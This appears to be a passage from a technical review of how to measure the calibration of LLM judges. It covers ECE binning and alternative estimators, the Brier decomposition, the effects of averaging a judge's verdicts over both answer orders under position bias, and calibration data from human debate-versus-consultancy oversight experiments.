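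The evidence on where to place the bin edges is clearer, and it favors equal-mass bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) ranked recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The rankings agreed much better across bin counts with equal-mass bins, which the paper calls adaptive, than with equal-width bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins had the smaller bias on all three image datasets. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where confidence was least concentrated near 1.

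### Other estimators

One correction works on squared gaps. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy, so subtracting an estimate of that variance removes most of the bias:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right].$$

Kumar and colleagues credit this *debiased* estimator to meteorologists and prove that the sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, not the number itself. For the three equal-mass bins of the twelve-verdict example, the mean squared gap is 0.019 and the correction is 0.069. The result is −0.050, which is negative because the gaps are smaller than would be expected from noise alone. The correction still can't detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

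Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method that chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that a sensible model's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so it adds equal-mass bins until one is less accurate than the bin below it. In the twelve-verdict example, three bins have accuracies of 50%, 75% and 75%. With four bins, accuracy drops from 67% in the lowest to 33% in the next, so the method stops at three. The method had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic simulated classifiers, but more on perfectly calibrated ones. Its assumption is riskier for judges, because a judge that is most confident when it favours a position could be less accurate at high confidence.

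Isotonic regression makes the same assumption, that accuracy doesn't fall as the verdict probability rises, and uses it to set the bin edges as well. It fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes, merging neighbouring verdicts wherever accuracy would otherwise fall. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* uses these steps in place of bins. For the twelve verdicts, the fitted accuracy is 0% at 0.52, 60% from 0.55 to 0.78, 80% from 0.85 to 0.98 and 100% at 0.99. The first and last steps are each based on one verdict, so the diagram still needs error bars.

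*Smoothed ECE* replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences and sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically.

A third approach adds up the errors in order. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the verdicts by confidence and plot the running total

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - q_i)$$

against $k/N$. The plot stays near zero for a calibrated judge and slopes downwards wherever the judge is overconfident, and the slope between two points is the average miscalibration of the verdicts between them. The distance from the highest point of the plot to the lowest (counting its start at zero) summarises it in one number, with no bins to choose. For the twelve verdicts this range is 0.147. The large-sample formula for a calibrated judge gives about 0.17, so this method finds no evidence of miscalibration either. The range has a weakness that ECE lacks, though. If overconfident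 and underconfident stretches alternate, the running total keeps returning towards zero and the range stays small.

The most thorough recent comparison is by Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*. They prove that no estimator of calibration error can be unbiased, and propose one that is biased downwards. The estimator fits a recalibration function to part of the data, then uses that function to predict whether each remaining verdict's confidence is too low ($s_i = 1$) or too high ($s_i = -1$). The estimate is the average of $s_i(y_i - q_i)$ over these held-out verdicts. If every predicted direction is right, the estimate's expected value is the true error. A wrong direction makes a positive contribution negative, so mistakes in the fitted function can only lower the expected value.

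To test V-ECE, they used 176 two-class classifiers on tabular data and generated new labels from a known calibration curve, so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data, as ordinary ECE does, overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%. Yet equal-mass ECE with 15 bins was about as accurate overall as the standard version of V-ECE, and equal-width ECE was less accurate than both. The estimators that reuse the data were also better at ranking models by calibration. These results are a good argument for keeping equal-mass ECE as the default for two-answer judges, though the test sets held between 915 and 10,177 cases, more than many judge studies have.

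### How much the choice of bins changes results

Khan and Misri recomputed Laya's expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four question types, with five binning rules. It was 0.133 with five equal-width bins, 0.143 with ten, 0.149 with 15 and 0.156 with 20, and 0.141 with ten equal-mass bins. The score could not have fallen from five to ten to 20 equal-width bins, because each step halves every bin and splitting a bin never lowers ECE. Laya's original confidences and two recalibrated versions ranked in the same order under every rule, but the best version's lead over the second ranged from 0.014 to 0.035.

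Stated confidence is more sensitive to the choice of bins. Dai and Wang calculated ECE with ten equal-width and ten equal-mass bins for two models answering multiple-choice questions, each using two confidence scales.

| Model | Scale | Equal-width ECE | Equal-mass ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
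| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The choice of bins changes ECE by up to 0.037 on the 0–100 scale, where both models tend to give a few round numbers, but by less than 0.01 on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang stress that the scales rank in the same order by ECE when the number of equal-width bins changes. But the 0–20 scale lowers ECE by about 0.03 for both models with equal-width bins and by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins. The second difference is too small to support a claim that the coarser scale improves calibration.

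Equal-mass bins aren't a safe reference here because they split tied confidences between bins. If a calibrated judge reports exactly 0.95 on 60 of 100 verdicts, the gap between confidence and accuracy expected from sampling noise rises from 0.02 to 0.06 when those 60 are divided into six bins of ten. Giving each common value its own bin and merging rare values with their neighbours works better.

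Si and colleagues found little difference between equal-width and equal-mass ECE for models that answer open-ended factual questions. The models' confidences came from model scores, which don't cluster on round numbers. Many of the calibration errors were also very large and in one direction. One model had an ECE of 0.482 before recalibration. When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of how the bins are chosen. The choice of bins matters most when the error is small or the confidences are tied.

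### What ECE leaves out

Even an exact ECE would measure only calibration. After Si and colleagues recalibrated one question-answering model, all its confidences on a difficult dataset lay between 0.1 and 0.5. ECE fell sharply, but correct and wrong answers had similar confidence, so users had little basis for deciding which to trust.

The Brier score includes the missing information. If all the verdicts in each group $b$ share one confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts, a result due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

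$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* is the calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better. *Resolution* measures how far accuracy in the bins differs from the overall accuracy $\bar y$. It is high when confidence separates verdicts that are usually right from those that are often wrong. *Uncertainty* depends only on overall accuracy. If confidence varies within the bins, the three parts add up only approximately.

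The three invented judges introduced earlier, each right on 70 of 100 pairs, all have an uncertainty of 0.21.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 on 50, 0.50 on 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 on 50, 0.59 on 50 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.178 |

Only resolution separates the first two judges, and it more than makes up for the third judge's poor calibration.

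In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 factual and mathematical questions answered by models from the Qwen2.5 family. The first was verbal confidence, taken from labels such as "certain" that they mapped to probabilities. The second was behavioural consensus, the agreement among ten sampled answers. The third was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

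| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioural consensus | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence has about half the ECE of behavioural consensus but also half the resolution, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and verbal confidence mostly stayed near that rate, which keeps calibration error low without identifying the correct answers. With ten evenly filled bins, sampling noise would add about 0.002 to both reliability and resolution. That is as large as the reliability term for verbal confidence, but much too small to explain the 0.032 difference in resolution.

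AUROC also measures discrimination, but reporting it alongside ECE still leaves out accuracy. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical examination questions. JEV had the better ECE (0.063 against 0.146) and the better AUROC (0.845 against 0.801), but it answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for GPT-6 Sol, and had a worse Brier score. Among about the most confident half of each model's answers, about 94% were correct. JEV's better ranking of its own answers only made up for its lower overall accuracy, so the answers a user would accept were no more accurate despite its better calibration.

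ECE can also hide opposite errors in different groups of questions. Laya's ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073, about half the average of 0.143 over the four question types, because overconfidence on questions with many options partly cancelled underconfidence on those with few. For a judge, the groups to check before any others are verdicts for the first answer and verdicts for the second, since errors from position bias can cancel in the same way.

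### A reporting standard

A calibration result for a judge should include enough detail for a reader to separate miscalibration from noise and from the choice of bins:

1. The source of the probabilities, the number of bins, the rule for their edges and the treatment of ties.
2. The count, mean confidence and accuracy of every bin, which also let readers merge bins and recalculate ECE.
3. A confidence interval from a bootstrap over questions.
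4. A simulated noise floor that uses the judge's own confidences and the same bins.
5. Accuracy, Brier score and AUROC.

A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement and recalculates the result each time. If the judge reads every pair in both orders, the two verdicts must stay together in each resample because they share one correct answer. For example, if a judge with 70% accuracy reads 200 pairs and always picks the same answer in both orders, there are only 200 independent outcomes, and the standard error of its accuracy is 0.032. Treating the 400 verdicts as independent would give 0.023. If the judge instead picks a different answer in each order for every pair, its accuracy over both orders is exactly 50% in every sample, so the standard error is zero. Resampling whole questions handles both cases and also keeps together pairs built from the same question.

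The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. Each resample contains the noise of the original data and adds more, so the interval tends to be too high. For Laya's overall ECE of 0.073, Khan and Misri report a 95% interval from 0.062 to 0.103, which extends almost three times as far above the estimate as below it. The noise floor is therefore needed as well. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) already reports calibration error relative to the floor of a matched, perfectly calibrated predictor.

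When a judge sees each pair in two orders, the analyst should simulate the floor separately for each order and for the averaged probability. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, a simulated outcome for that pair can follow only one of these probabilities.

Each ECE also needs its own noise floor, because the floor depends on the judge's confidence. With 40 verdicts per bin, moving confidences from about 0.95 to about 0.75 raises the floor from 0.027 to 0.055. A method that makes a judge less confident could therefore improve its calibration and still show a higher ECE on a small test set. To compare two methods on the same pairs, the analyst should calculate the difference in ECE within each bootstrap sample. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did this for JEV and GPT-6 Sol and found a difference of 0.083, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.100.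 They did not report ECE for a separate set of 34 clinical cases, because it is unstable in samples that small.

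## What averaging over both orders does to a probability

A judge that reads a pair in both orders produces two probabilities for the same answer. *Symmetrisation*, or order-averaging, replaces them with their mean. Let $u = p_1(A,B)$ be the probability that the judge gives answer A when A comes first, and $v = 1 - p_1(B,A)$ the probability it gives A when A comes second. The averaged probability is

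$$\bar p(A) = \tfrac12\bigl[\,p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\,\bigr] = \frac{u+v}{2}.$$

The judge that gave A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other has an average of 0.7. Badshah and colleagues use this formula. They prefer A when $\bar p$ is above 0.5 and take the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$ as the confidence.

Part of the effect of averaging on calibration follows from algebra alone, so the next three results hold for any judge and any set of pairs, even if the judge has no position bias.

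### Confidence falls only on flipped pairs

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the judge's confidences in the two orders. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, the new confidence $\bar q$ is simply their mean. If the pair flips, the judge gives A a probability of $q_1$ in one order and $1-q_2$ in the other, so

$$\bar p = \frac12 + \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}, \qquad \bar q = \frac12 + \frac{|q_1-q_2|}{2}.$$

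Subtracting this from the mean of the two confidences gives

$$\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} - \bar q = \min(q_1,q_2) - \frac12.$$

For example, a judge might prefer A with probability 0.8 and then, with the order reversed, prefer B with probability 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A. The averaged probability of A is 0.6, which is 0.1 below the mean confidence of 0.7. This gap equals the distance from the smaller confidence, 0.6, to 0.5.

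The two confidences can differ by at most 0.5, so a flipped pair cannot have an averaged confidence above 0.75. A user who accepts only verdicts above 0.75 therefore excludes every flipped pair.

Over a whole test set, averaging lowers mean confidence by $f m$, where $f$ is the flip rate and $m$ is the average of $\min(q_1,q_2)-\frac12$ on flipped pairs. The drop is small for a judge that rarely flips. Li and colleagues found that 95 of 1,850 pairs flipped for JEV and that only three of those flips had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so averaging can lower JEV's mean confidence by about 0.02 at most. If a judge flipped on 40% of pairs and the smaller of its two confidences on those pairs averaged 0.8, its mean confidence would fall by 0.12.

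### Accuracy depends on which order is more confident

Averaging leaves the verdict unchanged on stable pairs. On flipped pairs, where mean single-order accuracy is always 50%, the averaged verdict follows the more confident order. If that order is right on a fraction $a$ of flipped pairs (counting exact ties as half), then

$$\text{accuracy after averaging} - \text{mean single-order accuracy} = f\left(a-\tfrac12\right).$$

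Averaging therefore improves accuracy only if confidence is informative on the flipped pairs. It usually seems to be, since Badshah and colleagues measured higher accuracy with averaging for all four of their judges on all three main benchmarks.

The two results can be combined. Let $G$ be the mean single-order confidence minus the mean single-order accuracy, so that a positive $G$ means overconfidence. After averaging it becomes

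$$\bar G = G - f\left(m + a - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $a$ is at least ½, averaging never increases $G$, because $m$ can't be negative, and it lowers $G$ whenever some flips have both confidences above 0.5. Whether a lower $G$ is better depends on its value before averaging. For two judges that each flip on 30% of pairs, with $m = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$, averaging lowers mean confidence by 0.06 and raises accuracy by 0.03.

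| Judge | Confidence and accuracy, one order | Confidence and accuracy, averaged | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.84 and 0.73 | +0.20 to +0.11 |
| No overall gap | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.64 and 0.73 | 0 to −0.09 |

The overall gap is a lower bound on ECE, and ECE can change even when no pair flips. If a judge gives the better answer too much probability when it comes first and too little when it comes second, averaging can remove both errors and leave the overall gap unchanged.

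### The Brier score always improves

Let $Y$ be 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. For two answers, the squared error of A's probability equals the squared error of the confidence, because swapping the answers changes $p$ to $1-p$ and $Y$ to $1-Y$. Expanding the squares gives

$$(\bar p - Y)^2 = \frac{(u-Y)^2 + (v-Y)^2}{2} - \frac{(u-v)^2}{4}.$$

The Brier score of the averaged probability is therefore lower than the mean of the two single-order scores by exactly a quarter of the mean squared difference between the two orders' probabilities.

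The gain from averaging is the same whichever answer is correct. Readings of 0.8 and 0.6 for A average to 0.7. If A is correct, the two readings have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10, while the averaged reading has a squared error of 0.09. If A is wrong, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.50, and the averaged reading's is 0.49. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) traces the identity for squared error back at least to 1983 and proves a version for a large family of scoring rules.

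When a paper reports that averaging lowered a judge's Brier score relative to the mean score of the two single orders, the result is not evidence about calibration, because the score would also have fallen with randomly shuffled correctness labels. The result shows only how much the two orders disagree. Averaging beats the better of the two orders only if their Brier scores differ by less than half the mean squared difference between their probabilities.

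The same disagreement also determines how much confidence falls relative to performance. A calibrated judge that gives a probability $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, subtract the average of this quantity from the actual Brier score. The difference is zero for a calibrated judge, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one, although opposite errors can cancel in it. Averaging two readings lowers the actual Brier score by $\frac14E[(u-v)^2]$ and raises the average of $p(1-p)$ by the same amount. The difference therefore falls by

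$$\tfrac12 E\bigl[(u-v)^2\bigr].$$

This again requires no assumption about the judge. By this measure, averaging always moves a judge towards underconfidence, and the shift is larger when the two orders disagree more.

### Why the average of two calibrated readings is underconfident

Averaging two distinct calibrated probabilities gives an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this in *Combining probability forecasts* for any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts with positive weight on at least two of them. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) also credits a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with this result.

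For two readings with equal weights, the proof takes a few lines. Calibration of $u$ means that $E[Y \mid u] = u$, which implies $E[Y] = E[u]$ and $\text{Cov}(Y,u) = \text{Var}(u)$. The same holds for $v$. The covariance between the outcome and the average is then

$$\text{Cov}(Y,\bar p) = \frac{\text{Var}(u)+\text{Var}(v)}{2} = \text{Var}(\bar p) + \frac{\text{Var}(u-v)}{4}.$$

Dividing by $\text{Var}(\bar p)$ gives the slope of a linear regression of the outcome on the averaged probability:

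$$\beta = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(u-v)}{4\,\text{Var}(\bar p)}.$$

A calibrated average would have a slope of exactly 1. The slope is above 1 whenever two calibrated readings differ, because it equals 1 only if $u-v$ is constant, and the readings' equal means make that constant zero. As $\bar p$ moves away from its mean, the true frequency tends to move further, so the average is generally too cautious, though it can still be overconfident in some narrow range.

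As an extreme case, suppose a judge reads 1,000 pairs in which A is correct half the time. In each order, it gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, and its errors in one order are independent of its errors in the other. Each order is perfectly calibrated on its own, but the averaged probabilities are underconfident.

| Readings | Pairs | Averaged confidence | Accuracy |
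|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer preferred twice | 680 | 0.80 | 94.1% |
| Different answers preferred | 320 | 0.50 | 50% |

Each single order looked calibrated because it gave a probability of 0.8 to both groups, and the errors cancelled: 0.8 was too low for the stable pairs and too high for the flipped ones. Averaging corrects the flipped pairs but leaves the stable ones at 0.8, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.096 even though the Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.131. Recalibrating with a slope of 1.47 corrects the stable pairs by raising their lead over 0.5 from 0.3 to 0.441.

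Agreement between the two readings is also evidence, but averaging discards it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that the best calibrated prediction uses all the component probabilities, here the pair $(u,v)$, and not just their average. In the example, that prediction would be 0.941 after two readings of 0.8.

Two readings by the same model probably share most of their errors, so the effect for a real judge without position bias should be much smaller. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for $u-v$ and 0.3 for $\bar p$, the slope is only 1.03, and answers with an averaged probability of 0.80 would be correct about 81% of the time.

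The theorem also assumes strict calibration, meaning that $u$ and $v$ are each calibrated as probabilities that A is correct. A judge with a systematic position bias fails this condition. If the analyst assigns the labels A and B at random, the condition requires $u$ and $v$ to each have a mean of 0.5, but a judge that favours the first slot has a higher mean for $u$ than for $v$. Such a judge may still be calibrated on its confidence in the preferred answer, and then the formula for $\bar G$ applies instead. With $G=0$, averaging produces overall underconfidence unless $a \le \frac12 - m$.

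### Averaged neural networks

Researchers have studied the same effect in *deep ensembles*, which average the probabilities of several separately trained neural networks. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that if every network and the ensemble all have mean confidence equal to accuracy, the ensemble's accuracy can't exceed the average accuracy of its members. For two orders, the formula for $\bar G$ gives a more precise result. If the gap is zero before and after averaging, then $a = \frac12 - m$ and accuracy falls by $f m$. So if a judge starts with a zero gap and averaging makes it more accurate, the gap can't stay at zero.

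Wu and Gales then calibrated several kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and formed an ensemble of each kind by averaging its members' predictions. The ensembles were more accurate than their members but underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery averaged 30 networks trained on small data sets and found that this lowered confidence in every case they plotted. It improved calibration only when the individual networks were overconfident. Networks trained with *mixup*, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, tend to be underconfident already. With one averaging method on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 4.9% for the individual mixup networks to 9.1% for their average.

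*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports the same underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño, and notes that it can affect any method that gains accuracy by averaging probabilities. But according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora showed in 2004 that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

These results apply only partly to judges. Averaging separately trained networks raises accuracy because their errors partly differ. A judge's two probabilities, one for each presentation order, come from the same model, and much of the difference between them may be a systematic bias toward one position. Averaging over order therefore needs to be modeled separately.

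### A model of position bias

The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for a model's token probabilities is the lead of one letter's logit over the other's. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model a judge's log-odds for A as

$$s+b \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad s-b \text{ when A comes second}.$$

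Here $s$ is the judge's preference for A on content and $b$ is its position bias, positive if it favours the first slot.

Suppose $s=1$ on every pair, $b=2$, and A is correct with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The content preference is then perfectly calibrated, and position bias is the judge's only source of miscalibration. In a one-order test that shows A first on half the pairs, the judge always prefers whichever answer comes first.

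| Position of A | Probability of A | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.953 | 0.953 | 73.1% |
| Second | 0.269 | 0.731 | 26.9% |

Before averaging, ECE is $\frac12(0.222) + \frac12(0.462) = 0.342$, and accuracy is 50%. Averaging the two probabilities for A gives $\frac12(0.953+0.269) = 0.611$. The judge now prefers A on every pair and is right 73.1% of the time, so averaging has changed an overconfidence of 0.342 into an underconfidence of 0.120.

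Averaging the log-odds instead cancels the bias exactly:

$$\frac{(s+b)+(s-b)}{2} = s, \qquad \sigma(1) = 0.731.$$

The Brier score is 0.328 for a single order, 0.211 for averaged probabilities and 0.197 for averaged log-odds.

The error left by averaging probabilities grows with the bias. In this table $s$ stays at 1.

| Bias $b$ | ECE, one order | Averaged probability | ECE, averaged probabilities | ECE, averaged log-odds |
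|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.720 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.611 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.180 | 0 |

With a bias of 0.5 no pair flips, and averaging removes nearly all the error. With a large bias, each order's probability is close to 0 or 1, and their mean is close to 0.5 whatever the judge thinks of the content. Cai and colleagues give the exact amount of shrinkage:

$$\bar p - \tfrac12 = \left(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\right)\frac{1-t^2}{1-r^2t^2}, \qquad t = \tanh\frac b2,\quad r = \tanh\frac s2.$$

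For $s=1$ and $b=2$ the fraction is 0.48, so averaging probabilities removes just over half of A's lead over 0.5.

The model also explains why $a$ is often above ½. A pair flips when the bias is stronger than the content preference. In the more confident order, the bias and the content preference favor the same answer, so the verdict in that order matches the content preference. On flipped pairs, $a$ is therefore the accuracy of the judge's content preference. Since flips occur where that preference is weak, $a$ may be only a little above ½.

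### Choosing between probabilities and log-odds

Any two readings strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as $\sigma(s+b)$ and $\sigma(s-b)$ for some $s$ and $b$. Two of the results by Cai and colleagues therefore hold for any single pair, even if their model does not describe the judge accurately. Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds produce the same verdict, and averaging the log-odds gives higher confidence unless the readings are equal or the result is a tie. The choice between them therefore affects only calibration and the ranking of verdicts by confidence, not accuracy.

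Averaging log-odds is right about the confidence only if two further conditions hold.

Averaging log-odds gives a calibrated probability only if the content preference $s$ is calibrated. Suppose the judge exaggerates, so that $s=2$ where the true log-odds are 1, and $b$ is again 2. The judge's probabilities in the two orders are $\sigma(4) = 0.982$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Averaging log-odds gives $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, which is overconfident by 0.150. Averaging probabilities gives 0.741, very close to the true 0.731, because the shrinkage that did harm in the earlier example happens to nearly cancel the exaggeration here. The two errors won't match in general, so a good result from averaged probabilities on one benchmark may not carry over to another where the judge has a different bias.

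The bias must also be equal and opposite in the two orders of a pair. If it adds 3 to A's log-odds when A comes first but subtracts only 1 when A comes second, then a judge with $s=1$ produces readings of 0.982 and 0.5. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.881 again. These readings are identical to those of the exaggerating judge, so distinguishing the two faults requires evidence beyond the two probabilities, such as correctness labels.

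Averaging log-odds still removes a bias that varies from pair to pair, because the bias cancels within each pair. The variation does cause errors if a judge sees some pairs in only one order and the analyst corrects them all with one estimated $b$. It also affects averaged probabilities, which shrink further toward 0.5 on pairs with a larger bias. A pair with $s=1$ and no bias gets 0.731, whereas one with $s=1.5$ and $b=3$ gets only 0.586, even though the judge's content preference is stronger on the second pair. If $s$ is calibrated, averaging probabilities has ranked the two verdicts incorrectly, which lowers AUROC and harms calibration. This can't happen with a constant $b$, because $\bar p$ then always rises with $s$.

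Extreme probabilities are the main practical problem with averaging log-odds. If a judge gives A 0.999 in one order and 0.1 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 0.913, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.55. If the judge reports 0.999 too freely, 0.913 is dangerously high, and the 0.75 ceiling that averaging probabilities places on flipped pairs does not apply. A stated probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the combined probability is also 1 unless the other order gives 0, in which case the average is undefined. Analysts must therefore cap the probabilities first, and the result for pairs with a stated 0 or 1 can depend on the cap.

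The choice also matters for leaderboards. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each answer or system a single score and takes the log-odds of a win to be the difference between two scores. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2. Cai and colleagues prove that the log-odds of averaged probabilities almost never add up this way when there is a position bias. With $b=2$, averaging turns each lead of 1 into 0.45, which would add up to 0.90, but it turns the lead of 2 into 1.05. They add that the distortion can be close to a simple rescaling over the range of scores in a data set, so a fitted ranking needn't be far wrong.

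As Krüger explains, the mean of the probabilities is the natural combination for the Brier score, because it has the smallest average squared distance to the two readings. The mean of the log-odds is the natural combination for the *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Each combination improves on the mean single-order value of its own score by an amount that doesn't depend on which answer is correct. These improvements are therefore uninformative about calibration. Comparing the two combinations with each other on the same labelled pairs is informative, because the algebra doesn't determine which will score better.

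### Voting over the two orders

*Swap-and-Aggregate*, a simpler method that Badshah and colleagues use as a baseline, keeps only the verdicts and takes the share of orders that agree as the confidence. With two orders that share is either 1 or 0.5, so the reliability diagram has only two points. A pair that the judge decided with probability 0.51 in both orders gets the same confidence as one it decided with probability 0.99 in both.

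On stable pairs, voting gives a confidence of 1, which is overconfident if the judge makes any errors on them. On flipped pairs, calibration depends on how the analyst breaks the tie. Badshah and colleagues use the verdict from the averaged probabilities, which gives 73.1% accuracy at a confidence of 0.5 in the position-bias example. A coin toss would be perfectly calibrated, with 50% accuracy at a confidence of 0.5, but it would discard all the judge's information about the content.

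Voting is sometimes better calibrated than averaging. In the example with independent errors, accuracy on the 680 stable pairs is 94.1%, which is closer to voting's confidence of 1 than to the averaged 0.8. Voting's ECE is 0.040, compared with 0.096 for averaging. Voting has this advantage only when agreement between the orders is strong evidence that the verdict is correct. If the judge makes the same mistake in both orders, voting assigns it a confidence of 1, whereas the averaged probability can still be low. Averaging had the lower ECE in every comparison between the two methods that Badshah and colleagues reported for their main benchmarks.

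## Calibration of human and trained judges in debate experiments

The effect of averaging on a real judge depends on how well calibrated the judge already is. Much of the evidence on human calibration comes from research on *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two advocates defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when a well-informed opponent can attack it.

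Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one advocate, the consultant. The consultant has to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so the consultant's support for an answer is no evidence that it is correct.

Verdicts alone are enough to compare the two methods' accuracy. Judges in these studies also give probabilities so that users can discard doubtful verdicts, and one later experiment uses the probabilities to train the debaters.

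### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people at New York University took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their speeches and the short passages they chose to quote. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, then either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

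$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability of the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they really believe. A final report of 50% gives −1 before the penalty, whichever answer is correct. A report of 99% gives −0.01 if the verdict is right and −6.64 if it is wrong. The screen showed judges both possible scores before they committed themselves, and they learned the correct answer after every debate. These are good conditions for calibration.

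The researchers also ran both methods with GPT-4 as the advocate. They calculated the ECE of final verdicts with bins of 10 percentage points.

| Setting | Verdicts | Accuracy | Average score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

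Judges were best calibrated in human debate, but the samples were small. If the verdicts were spread evenly over the five bins above 50%, noise alone would give a calibrated judge an ECE of about 0.06 with 154 verdicts and 0.07 with 96. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.06 in ECE is only weak evidence that debate improves calibration. With GPT-4 as the advocate, there was almost no difference.

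The average scores are better evidence that the judges were miscalibrated. Human consultancies averaged four rounds, so the penalty accounts for about −0.2 of the −1.24. The remaining −1.04 is slightly worse than the −1 that judges would have scored by always answering 50%, although they were right 74% of the time. If they had always given their chosen answer a probability of 74%, they would have scored −0.83. In human debates, judges scored about −0.75 without the penalty, and would have scored −0.63 by always giving their chosen answer 84%. In both settings, judges lost more through miscalibration than they gained by varying their confidence between questions.

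Judges were overconfident in every setting when they reported more than 90% confidence. In human debates, final verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Some of these errors may be due to faults in the answer key, since the debaters rated about a tenth of the questions as ambiguous. The researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

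### Probabilities from every turn

The pattern below 90% comes from a reliability diagram that includes the judge's probabilities from every turn, not just the last. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so including every turn gives more than 400 points instead of 154 final verdicts and fills bins that would otherwise be nearly empty.

The extra points are not independent, because all the probabilities from one debate share the same correct answer. A judge who assigns 60%, then 75%, then 95% to the wrong answer adds an error to three bins, although the debate produced only one mistaken verdict. If a judge repeated the same probability for three rounds, the three points would contain no more information than one, and error bars that treated them as independent would be too short by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Resampling whole debates avoids this problem, just as resampling whole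 pairs does for a judge that reads both orders.

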